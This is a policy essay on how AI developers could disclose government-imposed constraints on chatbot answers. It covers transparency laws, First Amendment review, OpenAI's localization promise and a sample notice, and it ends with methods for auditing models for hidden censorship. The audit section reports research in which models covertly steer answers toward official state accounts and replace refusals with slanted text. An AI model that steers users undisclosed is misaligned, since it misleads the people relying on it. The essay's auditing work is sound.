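Publishing documents helps less if they are hard to use. Twitter sent the legal demands it received to Lumen, a public database. According to Elmas and colleagues, a researcher looking for one censored tweet there had to request the document, solve a CAPTCHA and open a PDF. Because a chatbot's answers are private, outsiders could not collect tags from them as they did from tweets, so the developer would have to publish the number of tagged answers and their topics itself.

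Readers can still tell from totals whether a company resists demands. Twitter received about 42,200 demands for removal in the first half of 2020 and complied with 31 percent. AI companies mainly publish counts of requests for users' data instead. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, for example, lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, but gives no number for demands to change ChatGPT's answers.

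A case from India suggests that a brief notice to users can help reverse a restriction. In July 2025, X (formerly Twitter) blocked the main Reuters account there. Users saw a message that X had withheld it "in response to a legal demand", according to Dawn's *Reuters X account restored in India after suspension over legal demand*. The IT ministry denied requiring the block. X replied that the government had ordered it on 3 July to block 2,355 accounts within an hour and had asked it to restore Reuters "after public outcry" (Newslaundry's *X says Reuters handles blocked after Modi govt request* (2025)). Quartz quotes the ministry as saying it had issued no new order that day.

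The two versions of events conflict, but the notice gave the public a reason to question the government. Reuters, however, had more than 25 million followers, and less famous accounts on the list could not count on an outcry. The Committee to Protect Journalists says in *X accuses India of press censorship after it blocks news outlets' accounts* (2025) that India still lacks a credible way to challenge such orders.

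Disclosing a legal constraint can help people challenge it. In one case before the Delhi High Court (2026), a user learned from X that the IT ministry had ordered the company to withhold his account. The ministry offered him a hearing before a committee if he proved his identity. In a parallel case before the same court, the user's lawyer argued that the order went beyond the grounds in India's IT Act. X says that Indian law restricts the company's ability to bring such challenges, so if a user never hears of an order, there may be nobody else who can contest it.

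In 2024, following the Oversight Board's advice, Meta began telling users whose posts it removes whether a government request was the reason. The company has published evidence that these notices reach people, but this does not show that anyone understood them or acted on them.

### Objections and replies

A notice may help people get around a justified ban. A German user who learns that national law limits an answer about the Holocaust can look for an American chatbot without that limit. But a notice can name the law and the type of content without revealing the content, as OpenAI promises to do in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). A government can also restrict speech openly and still greatly reduce its reach. In *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)*, Çetinkaya and Elmas (2025) compared 197 withheld accounts in the month before and the month after the restriction.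 The average account's new followers fell from 140 a day to 15, while a control group's fell only from 65 to 56. Likes and retweets fell by a quarter. The study did not compare restrictions with and without notices.

Liu and colleagues cite research on censorship showing that small obstacles deter many people even when determined users can overcome them. A notice disclosing a legal constraint does not remove the obstacle. Publishing a developer's full list of blocked keywords would be riskier, because people could use it to word their questions to avoid the filter, but an auditor can examine the list in confidence.

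Users may also ignore warnings, as most people ignore cookie banners. If a notice appeared under every answer about history, users would soon stop noticing it. Developers can reduce this problem by showing a notice only when a constraint changed the answer. That is fairly easy when a filter replaced the text and much harder when the constraint is in the model's weights, since nobody has seen the answer the model would otherwise have given. Notices can be useful even if few people read them, because a single notice may be enough for a journalist or a litigant.

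More troubling, notices may discredit accurate answers. Suppose a chatbot in Cyprus correctly calls the events of 1915 a genocide, and a notice adds that Cypriot law prohibits denying it. Some readers will conclude that the chatbot would otherwise have given a different answer. If the developer's version for other countries gives the same answer, the law hasn't changed it and the notice would be misleading. The developer can instead mention the law in its public list and show the answer without a notice. Where the law did change a true answer, for example by removing a hedge, the notice should also link to the historical evidence. Some readers will still distrust the answer, but they would have better reason to if they later learned that the developer had concealed the law's influence.

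A small developer, such as a five-person company that offers a tutoring app in 20 countries, cannot pay lawyers to study each country's speech laws. But it can list the constraints it has added itself and the orders it has received, since it had to know about them to comply. For other constraints, it can pass on the documents of the company whose model it uses. Searching for unintended constraints costs the most, and the model's original developer is better placed to do that once for all its customers.

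A published list of legal constraints may give false assurance. Readers may assume that every subject missing from the list is free of official influence, although informal pressure and constraints absorbed in training would not appear there. Psychologists have found a similar "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false headlines make unmarked ones seem more credible. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) assesses whether developers disclose their models' restricted behaviours and a default system prompt. A developer could publish both without indicating which restrictions a government had required. A company can remedy this by dating the list, stating what it leaves out and letting an independent auditor compare it with the company's records. A company that knows its list omits secret orders should not call it complete.

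American developers may also have a legal objection, because a law that requires disclosure compels speech, as does a law that requires an opinion. California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, reports that a federal judge gave the law a "more searching review" than courts have traditionally given disclosure laws. A duty to report that "a court in Ankara ordered us to hide these posts" would probably be easier to defend than a duty to call one's model biased. The objection does not apply to voluntary disclosure.

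### When each audience's claim is strong

Users have a strong claim to disclosure when a law steers an answer they are likely to rely on, as when a voter asks about a candidate's criminal record. The claim is stronger if the law belongs to a country where they do not live. It is weak when the model openly refuses something that almost every country prohibits, such as making child abuse images, because disclosing the law would tell users little they did not know.

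The public's claim to disclosure is strongest when officials restrict criticism of themselves, because they then have an interest in hiding how they use the rule. The claim is weaker when an order protects a private person, because publishing the details of a defamation order can repeat the false accusation it was meant to stop. A company can include such orders in its published totals without giving names.

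A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know about constraints in the weights before it signs a contract, because it may be unable to remove them. A buyer that requested the constraint is not entitled to be told about it, but takes on a duty to tell the product's users.

Independent auditors can justify seeing the most detail, including keyword lists and the text of orders, because they can keep it confidential. If the auditor is the regulator that issued the order, it already knows what it demanded, and records of which users triggered the restriction could help it identify dissidents. It should therefore not receive information about individual users.

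### When the law forbids disclosure

The *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, from the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, advises companies to disclose government interventions "where possible". Some countries' laws allow little disclosure. Google once explained on its transparency website that it could not publish details of requests to remove content because "Chinese officials consider censorship demands to be state secrets".

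SFLC.in's *Inherent Flaws in the Procedure for Content Blocking* says that India's Rule 16, which makes blocking orders confidential, prevents platforms from giving the affected people all the relevant details. SFLC.in is challenging the rule in India's Supreme Court. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, adds that officials often refuse to release an order even to the owner of the blocked material, which makes it hard for the owner to appeal. The secrecy covers a growing number of cases. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the authorities have ordered platforms to block scores of posts critical of the government this year without any transparent process.

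A developer should first establish exactly what the law forbids it to reveal. Even if it can't publish an order, it may still be allowed to tell users that the law limits an answer. Google withheld the details of Chinese demands but disclosed that they were secret. X told Indian users that it had acted on a legal demand, and later published the date of the order and the number of accounts involved. If even the existence of a constraint is secret, the developer has three options left.

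A company can withdraw from a market, as Google did in 2010 when it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and moved the service to Hong Kong. Withdrawal keeps the company from taking part in hidden censorship, but it may leave users with domestic services that censor more. GreatFire estimated in early 2013 that Google's share of the Chinese market, though only 5 percent, meant more than 25 million people. The case for leaving is therefore strongest when the law requires the company to deceive users about matters that affect their safety or their vote, and weaker when it requires silence on a few subjects.

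A company can disclose the constraint in a country where doing so is legal. This serves foreign users, buyers and auditors, who have an especially strong claim to know if the constraint is in weights they also use. People in the restricting country may never see the disclosure. The company's employees there may also be prosecuted for it, so a developer with no local staff can disclose much more freely.

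Some companies have tried to reveal secret orders by regularly publishing a statement that they have received none, then removing it when one arrives. Reddit's statement about secret American surveillance orders disappeared from its annual report in 2016. The method works only once and reveals nothing about an order's content, and some courts might treat the removal as disclosure.

Staying silent about a legal constraint is easier to defend if the company does not also deny that the constraint exists. A developer that is forbidden to label a slanted answer can have the model refuse instead, so that the user at least knows to look elsewhere. China allows little use of this option because it caps refusals at 5 percent of the questions a model should answer. A developer that has reached the cap must choose between steering users without telling them and leaving the market.

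## Disclosure duties and promises now in force, and how to write a notice

A US federal agency that buys a language model can ask the vendor what it changed to comply with any other government's regulation. The agency can do this under M-26-04, the purchasing memorandum that Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, signed in December 2025. The transparency rules of China, the EU and California have no equally direct provision.

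Agencies must request everything on the memorandum's minimum list of documents whenever they invite bids. They may also request items from its enhanced list if the planned use calls for more assurance, for example because the chatbot will answer the public.

| List | Subject | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Use policy | Appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product |
| Minimum | Model, system or data cards | Summaries of training, known risks and test scores |
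| Minimum | User resources | Tutorials, developer guides and similar help |
| Minimum | Feedback | A way to report answers that violate the truth-seeking or neutrality principle |
| Enhanced | Training and instructions | Steps that affect accuracy, system prompts, types of output that filters restrict, adversarial tests for bias, development work abroad, and changes for other governments' regulations |
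| Enhanced | Evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests, and benchmark scores, in several languages where necessary |
| Enhanced | Customer controls | Tools for adding instructions, comparing models or tracing an answer's sources |
| Enhanced | Resellers' changes | Filters, prompts or further training that a vendor added to someone else's model |

The item on other governments covers changes that comply with a "regulation from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", so it applies to rules from Colorado and California as well as China and France, and to filters as well as retraining. The item on development abroad may also reveal constraints that the vendor doesn't know about. A company that builds on Alibaba's Qwen would have to name China, and a careful buyer could then test the product on Chinese political topics.

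However, an agency has to choose to ask, and under the memorandum it should limit extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles. The word "regulation" clearly covers a regulator's rules, but a vendor could argue that it leaves out a single court order, a contract with a foreign ministry or a minister's complaint by phone. It also leaves out anything the vendor changed to please the federal government itself. A reseller can pass on only what the developer tells it. The memorandum does not require the agency to publish the vendor's answer or show it to the people who will use the chatbot.

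The neutrality principle of Executive Order 14319, which the memorandum implements, does mention those people. A developer may deliberately build a partisan or ideological judgment into a model if the user's prompt calls for it or if the judgment is "readily accessible to the end user". The memorandum does not define that phrase. Suppose a model calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China because its developer built in that judgment to satisfy Chinese regulators. A federal analyst who asks for Beijing's position has prompted the judgment. If the analyst asks only about Taiwan's status, the vendor has to show that the judgment was accessible. A notice under the answer would surely be enough. A sentence deep inside a long model specification, the developer's document on how its models should behave, might not be. A file on the contracting officer's computer would not be enough, because the analyst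 has no access to it.

An agency might accept less than a notice, because the order lets vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. But disclosure excuses only the ideological judgment. The truth-seeking principle has no disclosure exception, so a false answer to a factual question violates it even if the vendor clearly labels the answer.

### Transparency laws in China, the EU and two American states

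Clause 6.2 of GB/T 45654-2025, the Chinese standard that sets pass rates for models' answers, covers transparency. In CSET's translation, a chatbot's provider must state prominently, for example on its homepage, which people, situations and uses the service suits. It should also disclose which foundation model the service uses. Users must be able to find the service's limitations, a summary of its models and algorithms, and what personal information it collects and why. A provider that sells access through an API puts the same information in its documentation.

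Clause 6.2 does not mention blocked keywords or questions that the model must refuse. A provider could list its content restrictions under "limitations", but a warning that answers may contain mistakes would also fit. Clause 6.5 requires providers to announce that they will act against users who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy information", for instance by suspending their service. A user may therefore learn that some questions can get their service suspended, but not which ones.

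The EU's AI Act requires much more documentation but keeps most of it from users. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documents that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. These cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the developer optimized the model to do, and how it filtered its data. The required items don't explicitly include legal constraints, but a developer that rewarded certain answers to satisfy a government would find it hard to describe its design choices honestly without mentioning this. Businesses that build on the model receive a separate account of its capabilities and limitations. The public gets a summary of the training content, which covers the data's sources but not the model's answers. Many open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", so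 a European company that builds on a small Qwen model may receive neither set of documents.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The legal blog post *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. Most concern the data's sources, size, dates, copyright status and personal information. The ninth is whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. A developer that deleted articles about the Tiananmen crackdown to satisfy Chinese regulators should therefore report the deletion and the reason for it. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so the summary should also cover any set of approved answers used in post-training.

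AB 2013 does not cover system prompts or filters, and the "high-level" summary it requires leaves room for evasion. A developer might describe the deleted articles as "low-quality content". Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an illustrator may learn from a summary which datasets a company used, but not whether they include a particular drawing. Someone looking for missing political texts has the same problem. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports the law, reports in its guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published disclosures under it.

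California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Both laws concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so a developer can comply without mentioning a political restriction.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Does it cover a legal constraint on viewpoint? |
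|---|---|---|
| M-26-04, enhanced list | An agency that asks | Yes, if a non-federal regulation caused it |
| China, clause 6.2 | Users and the public | Not by name; "limitations" could include it |
| EU AI Act, technical documents | Authorities, on request | Indirectly, through design choices and data filtering |
| EU AI Act, training summary | The public | Hardly |
| California, AB 2013 | The public | Only if the developer used training data to build it in |
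| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | The public and state authorities | No |

### How much the First Amendment lets a law require

A state could fill these gaps with a law that required developers to list the constraints governments have placed on their models. Such a law would compel speech, so an American court would first have to decide how strictly to review it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

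- **Strict scrutiny** is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech. The government needs a substantial interest, the law must directly advance it, and the law may not be more extensive than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** is the most lenient. It allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome. The original case, from 1985, concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe costs.

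xAI challenged AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, arguing that it compelled speech, exposed trade secrets and was too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal court for central California, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bernal first found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which model to use or rely on.

xAI had argued that California was trying to influence the viewpoints of its models by targeting their data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this and noted that the phrase about "implicit and explicit biases" that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill. Some people might use the summaries to avoid a model they considered politically biased, the judge accepted, but in the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, Bernal called this a factor that consumers "are entitled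 to consider". That reasoning would also support telling them about a legal constraint.

Bernal then applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two commercial speech tests. The judge was inclined to regard the required information as factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Bernal thought at least some consumers could probably use the summaries. However, later evidence might show that the summaries help people little or that the law demands too much, so xAI still had a "distinct possibility" of winning. The judge also rejected the vagueness claim for now, partly because the statute follows the words "high-level summary" with a precise list.

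xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The company wants to confine *Zauderer* to rules against deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale, which LawAI warns would put many proposed AI transparency rules in doubt. California replied in July that AB 2013 regulates "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, supports the state. Its brief, which the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes, argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about products. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November.

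The same court's decision of 9 November on California's climate reporting laws offers a clue. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked a duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers, because that information concerns other people's conduct and companies would often have to estimate it. It also blocked a duty to report climate-related financial risks, which would have required companies to make "value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject".

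By analogy, a state could probably require a developer to report that it filters a particular topic in Turkey because of a particular court order, since the developer knows this and it concerns its own product. A duty to investigate and report every constraint in someone else's model would be riskier for the state, because the developer might have to guess. The state could reduce that risk by asking only for documents the developer has already received. A duty to rate how "censored" a model is would be the hardest to defend, because it would require an opinion on a political subject.

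The court upheld the duty of companies to report their own emissions, even though it did not accept that companies routinely mislead people when they discuss climate change. If other judges follow this reasoning, a state would not have to prove that AI developers deceive their users before requiring them to disclose legal constraints.

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social networks to report on their moderation of hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. It suggested that the state could instead require companies to disclose the policies they already had. A register of legal constraints should therefore ask developers which rules they apply, without making them sort those rules into the state's political categories. All these rulings came early in their cases, and courts elsewhere in the country need not follow them.

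### OpenAI's promise and the version for the Emirates

Companies can volunteer information that a state might not be able to demand. In February 2026 OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would indicate "in each model response" any content it had omitted because of legal requirements, including what type of information was removed and why. ChatGPT would also identify any information it had added. These notices would reach the person reading the affected answer, whereas disclosures under M-26-04 go to the buyer before the purchase.

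The promise appeared in a post on localization, the adaptation of a product to one country's language, law and norms. According to the post, localization may affect "language or tone" but not "the substance or balance of facts". This rule would be hard to apply to some legal constraints. If ChatGPT wrote "the events of 1915" in Turkey instead of "the Armenian genocide", OpenAI could call this an omission, an addition or merely a change of language, and the last would require no notice. Promising a notice whenever a law changes the meaning of an answer would be safer.

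OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is also more permissive than the post. Its October 2025 version bars localization from overriding the more important principles "except as it relates to legal compliance", while the post states the rule without that exception. A law that required a slanted account of a war would fall within the exception, though ChatGPT would still have to mark what it left out or added. OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October 2026, so anyone relying on the older wording should check the current version.

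Both documents limit these commitments to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The October 2025 Spec encourages companies that use OpenAI's API, and organizations that administer ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

OpenAI is developing a chatbot with G42 for the government of the United Arab Emirates. According to Albergotti, the ordinary ChatGPT will remain available there and will show a message when local law restricts an answer. A shopkeeper in Dubai who asks ordinary ChatGPT about a forbidden subject should therefore see a notice, but a civil servant who asks the government's version the same question might get the monarchy's account without one. This would not break OpenAI's promise.

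OpenAI's post describes a pilot for students in Estonia that adapts ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions, to local curricula. Nothing suggests that Estonia wants a political slant, but the promise may not cover these students either, because their institutions provide the service.

OpenAI answers in the Spec that people can always use the consumer product to get a "transparent experience". That helps someone who suspects a slant and can compare the two versions, but it does little for a civil servant who has no such suspicion or whose ministry blocks the consumer version on office computers. Some of OpenAI's rules apply everywhere, including bans on using its models for "manipulation" or for eroding participation in civic life. A hidden political slant might break those rules, but OpenAI would decide whether it did.

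A government contract could close the gap by requiring the same notices for civil servants. The two companies were still working out the details in February, so the Emirati version may include the notices. They would be harder to build, because OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country through post-training, which leaves no record of the unaltered answer.

### Drafting a notice and a register entry

Suppose that the invented country of Estavia passes a Historical Records Act. Section 14 forbids AI services to give any death toll for the 1987 shootings at Port Velis except the government's figure of 12. Historians' estimates run from 90 to 140. A company that decides to stay in the country could put this notice under an affected answer:

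> Estavian law changed this answer. Section 14 of the Historical Records Act lets us give only the government's death toll for the 1987 Port Velis shootings, which is 12. We have left out other published estimates. This limit applies to people using our service in Estavia. Details are in entry EST-03 of our public register.

The notice identifies what was added (the official figure) and what was left out (the other estimates) without repeating the forbidden numbers. Readers learn that they can trust the rest of the answer as much as any other answer, and they learn what to look for elsewhere. The notice doesn't say that the official figure is wrong, since the law might forbid saying that too.

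Few users will want more than this, but journalists, buyers and auditors will. The register entry is for them.

| Field | Entry EST-03 |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Historical Records Act 2026 (Estavia), section 14, with a link to the text. We have received no individual order. |
| Requirement | We may give no death toll for the Port Velis shootings except the government's. |
| Topics | The number of deaths only. We do not restrict answers about the date, the army units involved or calls for an inquiry. |
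| Places | Connections from Estavia, in every language |
| Products | Our website and apps, and our API when a customer serves people in Estavia. Our downloadable models are unaffected. |
| Method | An instruction in the system prompt, and a filter that replaces other figures. We did not change the model's weights. |
| Our own choices | The filter also removes estimates from quotations. The law is unclear on this, and we chose the cautious reading. |
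| Notice to users | Under every answer that the instruction or filter changes |
| Dates | Law in force: 1 July 2026. Our change: 29 June 2026. Last check: 15 November 2026. |
| Answers affected | 4,310 by the last check |

The field for the company's own choices separates the mandated position from the company's policy. Without it, the company could blame Estavia for removing quotations that the law may allow, and Estavian officials could deny responsibility for the whole restriction. From the entry on method, a business customer can learn that a downloaded copy is free of this constraint. A company that had retrained its model would have to write that downloaded copies are constrained too, and warn that people outside Estavia might also get the official figure. A US agency asking for changes under M-26-04 would also find most of the information it needs in this entry.

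Many companies would be tempted to write something shorter:

> Some responses may be limited or modified in certain regions to comply with applicable laws and policies.

This sentence would be true whether the company had changed one number in one country or rewritten the history of twenty countries. Someone in Port Velis who reads that 12 people died has no reason to think the sentence refers to that number. A journalist can't tell which government to question, and an auditor has no claim to test. The phrase "laws and policies" also doesn't distinguish what the company had to do from what it chose to do.

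A notice can also include too much. The company may believe that section 14 is shameful censorship, and in most countries it is free to say so, but that opinion belongs in a blog post. Including it in the notice would add no information about the answer and might expose the company's Estavian staff to prosecution.

The company needs a rule for when to show the notice. With a filter, it can show the notice whenever the filter replaces a figure. The effect of the instruction in the system prompt is harder to track, because the model may leave out the historians' estimates, and the filter would then have nothing to replace. The company could use separate software to detect every answer that gives a death toll for Port Velis and show the notice under each one. If it had trained the restriction into the weights, it would need the same method and should write that the law "may have changed" the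 answer, since it could not be sure. Some notices would be unnecessary, but the subject is narrow enough that they would not bother many people.

Notices can also disappear when another company's product displays the answer. A travel app that uses the API might show the text about Port Velis without the notice. The provider can attach the notice as a separate data field, much as Twitter attached country tags to withheld tweets, and require customers by contract to display it. The web has a similar convention, status code 451, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, approved in December 2015 for pages that are unavailable for legal reasons. Under the standard, the response should explain who made the demand, which law is involved, and which people and material it applies to.

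If Estavia later repeals section 14, the company should remove the notice but keep the register entry and add an end date. That way, a student who copied the figure of 12 into an essay in 2026 could still find out where it came from.

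## Testing a model for hidden constraints

A register entry like the one for Port Velis makes claims that outsiders can check, such as which topics and products a restriction affects. An auditor can test each claim by questioning the model. The same questions may also reveal constraints that the developer has never disclosed, or doesn't know about. An audit can proceed in five steps:

1. Choose topics from the text of the law.
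2. Write paired prompts, which are identical except for one feature, such as the country they name.
3. Ask them in several languages.
4. Put them to the hosted service and, if the developer has published the weights, to a downloaded copy.
5. Score refusal, steering, omission and factual error separately.

### From the legal text to a set of questions

To test for constraints from France's Article 24 bis, an auditor should ask a model about the crimes judged at Nuremberg. Testing for constraints from China's standard requires questions about 31 risks. The auditor should also ask about related topics that the law doesn't restrict, because developers may restrict more than they have to. For Port Velis, these would include the army units involved and the calls for an inquiry.

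Auditors who test only notorious subjects can miss many constraints. Colville, Yang and colleagues point out in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, that most early tests of DeepSeek stuck to topics such as the Tiananmen massacre. They tested models from ten companies and found official framing in all ten, on subjects that included religion and culture. These tests were qualitative, so they show that the framing exists but not how often it appears. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* covered far more sensitive topics (646) but compared them with only 20 harmless ones, so one odd answer among the 20 would shift the comparison by five percentage points.

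Paired prompts show whether a model treats one subject differently from a similar one. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) removes the political element from a request and checks whether refusals fall. If a model refuses to summarize a banned politician's speech on housing but summarizes the same speech once the name is removed, it is reacting to the politician rather than to anything dangerous in the speech. To test the US Energy Department's neutrality clause, an auditor could ask for the best case for a Republican tax plan and then the best case for a Democratic one.

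Both subjects in a pair should be about equally well known. Otherwise the model may give a worse answer about one simply because its training data contained fewer texts on that subject.

### Languages, locations and copies

A model can pass an audit in one language and fail it in another. For *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 21,708 answers from nine open-weight models that can interpret images. The Chinese government's account was favoured in 16 percent of the Chinese answers and 6 percent of the English ones. The rate was higher in Chinese for every model, including the two from outside China. *Model Audit* found the same pattern in commercial models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so a language gap alone is poor evidence of a legal mandate.

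If a model's answers differ between two languages, testing a third helps show which of the two is unusual. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* describes a study that used Finnish for this purpose. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an audit for the testing company Vals AI, used five languages, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately. Answers were slightly more favourable to China in the Simplified characters used on the mainland than in the Traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

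The language of a prompt does not always affect the answer. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders put over 100 prompts to three hosted Chinese chatbots and got nearly the same answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. Filters that work in every language could explain this, but the choice of questions may also explain why the results differ from those of tests where language mattered.

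A model's answers can also depend on where it appears to be in use. Ozerov added a system prompt stating that a company in a particular country was using the model. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. An auditor should therefore vary the stated location and connect to hosted services from the country whose law is at issue.

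Comparing the hosted service with a downloaded copy helps show whether a constraint is in the model's weights or added by the service. Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, censored little when they ran it themselves but much more on its official website. An auditor might have attributed that censorship to the weights after testing only the website, but would have missed what most users see if they had tested only the weights.

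The form of a refusal is another clue to whether it comes from a filter or from training. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* distinguishes error messages, canned refusals (the same text in reply to different questions) and refusals written by the model. It assumes that errors and canned refusals come from filters and that refusals written by the model come from training. In its tests of 14 models on 2,371 political figures, the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned refusals, while DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. But developers can also train a model to recite a fixed text, so testing a downloaded copy, where one exists, gives better evidence.

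### Scoring the answers

An auditor of the Port Velis restriction could score each answer as follows.

| Score | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model gives no substantive answer | "I can't discuss this event." |
| Steering | Wording or selected facts favour the approved account | "Twelve rioters died as the army restored order." |
| Omission | The answer lacks a fact that the auditor listed beforehand | It gives the date and place but no death toll |
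| Factual error | The answer contradicts the auditor's sources | It dates the shootings to 1978 |

One answer can have several of these faults. An omission also counts as steering if it favours the approved account, but a short answer may leave out the same fact for harmless reasons.

Testers need to read the answers rather than rely on software that searches for phrases such as "I cannot". In Yang and colleagues' test, such a search found 73 percent of explicit refusals but only 4.6 percent of the answers that favoured the official account. One model, for example, described the tanks near Tiananmen Square as a "military parade", which a search for refusals would not catch.

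Omission is the hardest fault to score, because someone has to decide what a good answer would include. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* counts a point as missing from a model's answer if at least 80 percent of the models mention it. This spares the auditor that decision, but it makes a mostly Western group of models the standard. The method also worked poorly on China, because the models reached 80 percent agreement on at least one point for only 9 of 57 political figures.

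Yang and colleagues instead listed the expected facts for each image in advance. About 85 percent of all answers omitted or misstated at least one of them, mostly through ordinary omissions. An omission rate is therefore hard to interpret until the auditor compares it with the rate on harmless subjects.

Combining the scores creates another problem, because the result depends on how refusals are counted. Ozerov rates answers from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable), and readers of the charts can choose to count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or exclude it. A model that refuses often will look moderate if refusals count as 0 and strongly pro-China if they count as +1.

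### Falling refusals, rising steering

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows what an auditor can miss by counting only refusals. Frank tested nine open-weight models from five developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, OpenBMB and Microsoft). The main set had 32 prompts on eight subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, with wording that ranged from neutral to provocative. Frank paired each prompt with one that had the same structure but a different subject, matching Tiananmen with Kent State, where the US National Guard shot students in 1970, and Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent.

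Another 16 prompts contained the more provocative questions in Chinese. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the steering in each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Party talking points), and Frank counted refusals separately. All nine models averaged about 1 on the parallels. Alibaba's Qwen models did very differently on the Chinese prompts.

| Model | Release | Refusals out of 16 | Average steering in the other answers |
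|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 each | 5.00 each |

The judge gave the newest models' answers the highest possible steering score. An auditor who counted only refusals would have reported a great improvement, because the refusal rate fell from 25 percent in 2025 to zero in 2026.

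The numbers behind this result are small. If two models were equally likely to refuse, a gap as large as four to zero would occur by chance about one time in ten. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short scripts that the judge also rated as similar to refusals. Steering was already high in 2024, so the rise to 5.00 was modest, and nobody checked the top scores against human ratings.

Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from 2,412 answers by each of four generations of Qwen's image-reading models. The share that favoured the official account rose from 4.8 percent to 7.2, 21.4 and then 33 percent. Refusals fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in the third generation, then rose to 4.6 percent in the fourth. The models differ in size and, in one case, basic design, so these shifts may not reflect a change in Alibaba's policy.

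The pattern extends beyond Qwen but is not universal. In October 2026, Ozerov found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's latest rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions instead. But when Ozerov asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, the model answered "Yes" and began to list the main areas.

Frank's clearest example of a language effect is another Zhipu model, GLM-Z1. In English, it answered all 32 sensitive prompts with accurate historical detail, including the most provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused three of 16 prompts according to one of Frank's tables and four according to another, on the topics of Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. An audit in English would have missed these refusals. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also refused only in Chinese.

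Two people also reviewed 128 answers in Chinese from four of the models. Frank reports propaganda in 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 78 percent of those from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. It reports none in the answers from Zhipu's GLM-4, 88 percent of which were accurate. Models from companies subject to the same law can therefore behave very differently.

### Too few questions and unreliable judges

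Frank also screened 46 models from 28 developers through an online service, comparing how often each censored the sensitive prompts and their parallels. Errors made the results for eight models unusable. Of the other 38, four censored the sensitive prompts much more often: Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE (by 74 percentage points each), Amazon's Nova (38 points) and a model from the Chinese company Meituan (21 points). Four more had gaps of 10 to 20 points, and 29 had gaps of less than 10 points in either direction. The remaining model censored the parallel prompts more often, by 10 points.

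An earlier run with only eight prompts had produced very different results. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a gap of 88 points with eight prompts and 9 with 32. The gap for MiniMax's model fell from 61 points to 0. ERNIE had seemed to censor the Western parallels more, by 50 points, but the larger test reversed that result.

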